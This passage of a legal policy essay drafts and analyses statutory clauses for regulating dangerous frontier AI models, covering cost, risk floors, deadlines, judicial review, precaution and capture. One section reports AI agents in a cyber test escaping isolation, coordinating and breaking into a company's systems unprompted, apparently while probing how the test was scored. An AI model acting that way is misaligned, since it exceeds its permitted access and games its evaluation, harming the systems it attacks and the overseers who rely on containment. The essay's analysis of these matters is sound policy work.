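> *Cost.* The Secretary shall not consider cost in deciding whether a model meets the trigger or how much protection is adequate, but shall consider any danger to life that a safeguard would create. The Secretary shall consider cost when choosing among safeguards that give adequate protection.

> *Floor.* The Secretary shall disregard a risk if the high end of the credible range implies less than one death and less than $20 million in damage a year.

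Congress could make a different choice about cost, but it should do so explicitly. *Whitman* and Judge Mikva's nuclear decision support a ban on considering cost when an agency decides what is safe. The clause avoids the word "appropriate" because judges in *Michigan v. EPA* and *MetLife* read it to include cost. Courts could read "reasonable" the same way. Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that Senate negotiators were discussing a duty on AI companies to take reasonable precautions, but it could not find out what would count as reasonable.

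The floor uses the same ratio as the definition of a catastrophe, since $1 billion divided by 50 people is $20 million per person. *Public Citizen v. Young* shows why Congress should include a floor, as the court found that the Delaney clause had no exception for trivial risks. A floor also addresses the concern in the benzene case that an agency would regulate tiny risks at great expense. Its drawback is that companies will dispute the estimates, but they would have to bring down the high end, which is harder than disputing an average.

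### Deadlines, advisers and review

> *Duty.* A developer may release a covered model only if the Secretary finds that the required safeguards are in place. The Secretary shall decide within 90 days of receiving complete test results, and shall answer any petition for a stricter safeguard within 180 days.

> *Advice and revision.* Independent experts with no financial interest in a developer shall advise the Secretary each year, stating their scientific conclusions separately from their policy advice. The Secretary shall explain any departure from the scientific conclusions. The Secretary may revise a safeguard at any time after considering the evidence relevant to the change, without repeating the annual review.

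The phrase "only if" comes from pesticide law, and in the chlorpyrifos case it barred EPA from leaving the product on sale while the agency was undecided. *NRDC v. Train* supports reading "shall" as a binding duty. *Massachusetts v. EPA* is less helpful because it left the agency wide latitude over timing, so the clause states the number of days.

The advisers' instructions come from *Mississippi v. EPA*, where the court could not tell whether the experts were describing the science or their own preferred margin of safety. The final sentence addresses whether an agency must finish a "thorough review" before revising a standard early, which is the question now before the Supreme Court in *Kentucky*. The statute should settle that question in advance, because AI companies may release several models in the time EPA takes to review one pollutant.

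*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* goes further, recommending that Congress save time by exempting model licensing from White House review and the usual public comment period. Skipping comment would be risky because the agency will have a thinner record and will first hear the best objections in court. In *Kentucky*, the fine-particle limit survived partly because EPA had answered its critics one by one before anybody sued. Congress could instead allow a temporary order without comment and have it lapse unless a full rule replaced it.

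### A judge's order or a judge's review

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Reuters reported that Senate negotiators were also considering a role for the courts.

If the Secretary must ask a court for an order, the judge may have to decide whether the danger exists, as the trial judge did in *Reserve Mining* after 139 days of evidence. A judge reviewing an agency's decision asks instead whether it was rational. An independent check is worth having when an official can shut down a company's main product. A drafter who wants that check but also wants the Secretary to be able to act on uncertain risk should add that the judge must grant the order if the Secretary's finding is reasonable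 and the record supports it.

### An invented rule

Suppose the Secretary issues a rule on cyberattacks. Under the rule, a model exceeds the capability level if it can break into at least 10 of 40 well-defended practice networks on its own. The developer of such a model may not release it until outside testers have tried 1,000 times to get it to attack a network of this kind and have succeeded no more than 20 times. Four models exceed the level, and compliance costs about $30 million per model.

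The advisers consider an attack that shuts down hospitals and power in winter and kills 2,000 people. Their credible range for the yearly chance that an unprotected model contributes to it runs from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 200, with a best estimate of 1 in 5,000. Expected deaths per year are

2,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.01 at the low end

2,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.4 at the best estimate

2,000 ÷ 200 = 10 at the high end

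Only the high end is above the floor of one, so the rule depends on the clause that lets the Secretary act on it.

The record would include two events from 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its own safety framework.

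The breach shows that AI agents can attack a real company without being told to, and that a developer's containment can fail. A court could hardly call that conjecture. The breach does not show how often such attacks will happen, or that one would kill anybody. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and Baker Botts notes that the incidents disclosed so far have caused neither widespread deaths nor $1 billion in damage. The Astra rating is evidence of what a model can do if nothing restrains it, but not of how likely somebody is to use it to cause a disaster. The rating would still help the Secretary in court, because a company that has rated its own model critical would struggle to argue that the risk was imaginary.

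The absence of a catastrophe so far also proves little. If models this capable have been in use for a combined five years without one, we can rule out only rates above about 0.6 catastrophes a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

### How two judges might rule on it

A judge who follows *Lead Industries* would start from the margin of safety and the Secretary's judgment. She would not require the experts to agree, and she would let the Secretary choose 1 in 200 if the advisers explained why that figure is credible. But she would want a reason for each number, and the 20 successes in 1,000 attempts are a problem. A 2 percent success rate sounds low, yet an attacker who can try 50 times has a chance of

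1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent

of getting through at least once, if the attempts are independent. If the developer closes an account after three attempts, the chance per account falls to about 6 percent. A rule that said nothing about repeated attempts would be in trouble even before a sympathetic judge, because the Secretary would have overlooked an important part of the problem.

A judge who follows the benzene plurality would first ask whether the present risk is significant. The plurality discussed risk to an individual, contrasting a chance of 1 in a billion with 1 in 1,000. Ten expected deaths a year among some 340 million Americans is an annual risk of 1 in 34 million per person, or roughly 1 in 450,000 over a 75-year life. That individual risk looks close to trivial, so the weighing clause requires the Secretary to count everyone the event could hurt.

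If the statute contained that instruction, he would probably accept that the Secretary may regulate. It would help that the rule applies to only four models and costs $120 million in all, whereas OSHA's policy might have reached thousands of chemicals. He would look harder at the evidence for the 1 in 200 estimate. The plurality allowed cautious assumptions that "reputable scientific thought" supports, so a few experts' guesses would not be enough, but test results and a documented method for estimating the chance of misuse might be. He would also ask how much the safeguard reduces the risk, and would send back a rule that left an attacker a 64 percent chance of succeeding.

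The two judges would disagree mainly about the high-end estimate. If the advisers had no defensible method for it, the first judge might still uphold the rule based on the tests and the breach. The second probably would not, unless he followed Justice Powell, who was willing to rely on expert opinion when no reasonable estimate was possible.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a general precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk and the principle taken literally forbids them all. For example, withholding an AI model that is good at finding software flaws may keep criminals from using it, but it also prevents hospitals from using the model to find flaws in their own systems before criminals do.

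Sunstein's objection is strong against a principle meant to cover all risks, but weaker against a statute in which Congress has named the dangers it cares about. He also defended a narrower form of precaution against catastrophes whose probability is unknown. The cost clause requires the Secretary to count the lives a safeguard might endanger, which EPA neglected to do when it banned asbestos brakes. The comparison is still hard, since the benefits of an unreleased model may be as speculative as its dangers.

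*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI's possible threat to humanity's existence could in theory require precautionary regulation under international law, and criticizes opponents for using scientific uncertainty to ignore calls for it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns against regulating new technology too early. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that rules for specific applications would manage the risks of large language models better than general rules. That approach works for a medical chatbot, but less well for a model that attacks a company during a test, before anyone has applied it to anything.

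### The cost of false alarms

Dangerous models may be rare even above the capability level. If so, most of the models that a test flags will be harmless. For example, if 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that catches 90 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the rest will flag 18 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones. About five in six alarms would be false.

If each false alarm costs $50 million, the total is $4.9 billion. If each of the 18 dangerous models had a 1 in 10 chance of causing $10 billion in damage, stopping them saves an expected $18 billion. If the chance was 1 in 100, stopping them saves an expected $1.8 billion, which is less than the false alarms cost. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) compares the same two mistakes, wrongly stopping a technology and wrongly allowing it, and finds a middle range in which regulators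 do best to wait and monitor.

Nobody knows the true figures, so this objection cannot be dismissed. It suggests relying on safeguards that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as limiting who may use a capability, and reserving a halt for severe test results. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has proposed an approach that avoids advance estimates. Its model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make developers pay for catastrophic harm whether or not they were careless. But the institute writes that such harm could be too large for any insurer to absorb. A company that expects to go bankrupt in a disaster also has less reason to fear liability. Liability would probably work better alongside safeguards than instead of them.

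### Capture

AI companies know far more about their models than the government does, so they may shape the tests they have to pass, depending partly on who evaluates them. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organizations, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government do its own testing. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

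A public record, a right to petition and advisers without financial interests would help outsiders notice a lenient rule. They would not stop a large company from welcoming strict rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford. Setting the capability levels by what a model can do instead of by company size would not solve that problem either.

### Free speech

The First Amendment may also apply, and Congress cannot avoid it through wording. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that it protects computer source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit nevertheless upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Under that reasoning, a rule about breaking into networks has a fairly good chance of being upheld, much better than a rule forbidding a model to explain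 how hacking works.

Even for a rule about function, the Supreme Court's test in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) requires the government to show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural". A precautionary trigger cannot lower that burden, so the record would have to satisfy the Constitution as well as the statute. The requirement of approval before release is probably the part most open to challenge, since courts distrust any system that makes speakers wait for a license. The 90-day limit helps, but a court might insist that the developer be allowed to release the model if the Secretary misses that deadline.

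### Broad words and nervous judges

Judges may look for ways to narrow broad wording, as the benzene plurality did and as the states in *Kentucky* now want the Supreme Court to do. The model provision is lenient about proof, so it is meant to be strict about everything else. It names the dangers, lists the measures, defines a catastrophe and sets a floor. Judges worried about unlimited power can enforce these limits, so they have less need to invent their own.

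However, the Secretary would have to go back to Congress to address a new danger outside the three categories, such as mass manipulation of voters. Adding "and any similar risk" would avoid that, but opponents could then argue that the Secretary can regulate almost anything.

### An agency that does not want to act

Every clause so far helps an agency that wants to regulate, but an administration that acts without a statutory duty can stop whenever it likes. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reported that he nevertheless set up a task force in October to study the risks and recommend how to strengthen the government's response under existing powers. Hashim and colleagues write that the task force gave developers until December 31 to hire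 outside safety auditors, and that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to approving models.

A 90-day deadline forces the Secretary to make a decision but does not control what he decides, as EPA's 2017 denial of the chlorpyrifos petition showed. A Secretary who thinks the danger is exaggerated could set the capability levels so high that no model reaches them, or adopt the advisers' lowest estimate and explain why. The wording that protects a cautious judgment in court would also protect either of these decisions.

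It may also be hard to find anyone with standing to sue. Lack of standing defeated the unions and health groups in the 2026 asbestos case, and a person who bears only a small share of a nationwide risk would have even more trouble. A state might do better, as Massachusetts did by citing its loss of coastline, but no state has yet suffered a comparable loss from AI. Even if Congress authorizes citizens to sue, the Constitution still requires them to show an injury.

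Congress can avoid making one official the only safeguard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* recommends that any federal override of state law be narrow, and that obeying the federal rules not protect a company from lawsuits. The three proposals in Congress also leave stronger state laws in force. Anthropic's draft would override some of those laws and bar every other federal agency from halting a model, so if the Commerce Department did nothing, few others could intervene.

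Timing is also a difficulty. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the Act's other measures would start only after 18 months. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but it considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Republicans hold the White House.
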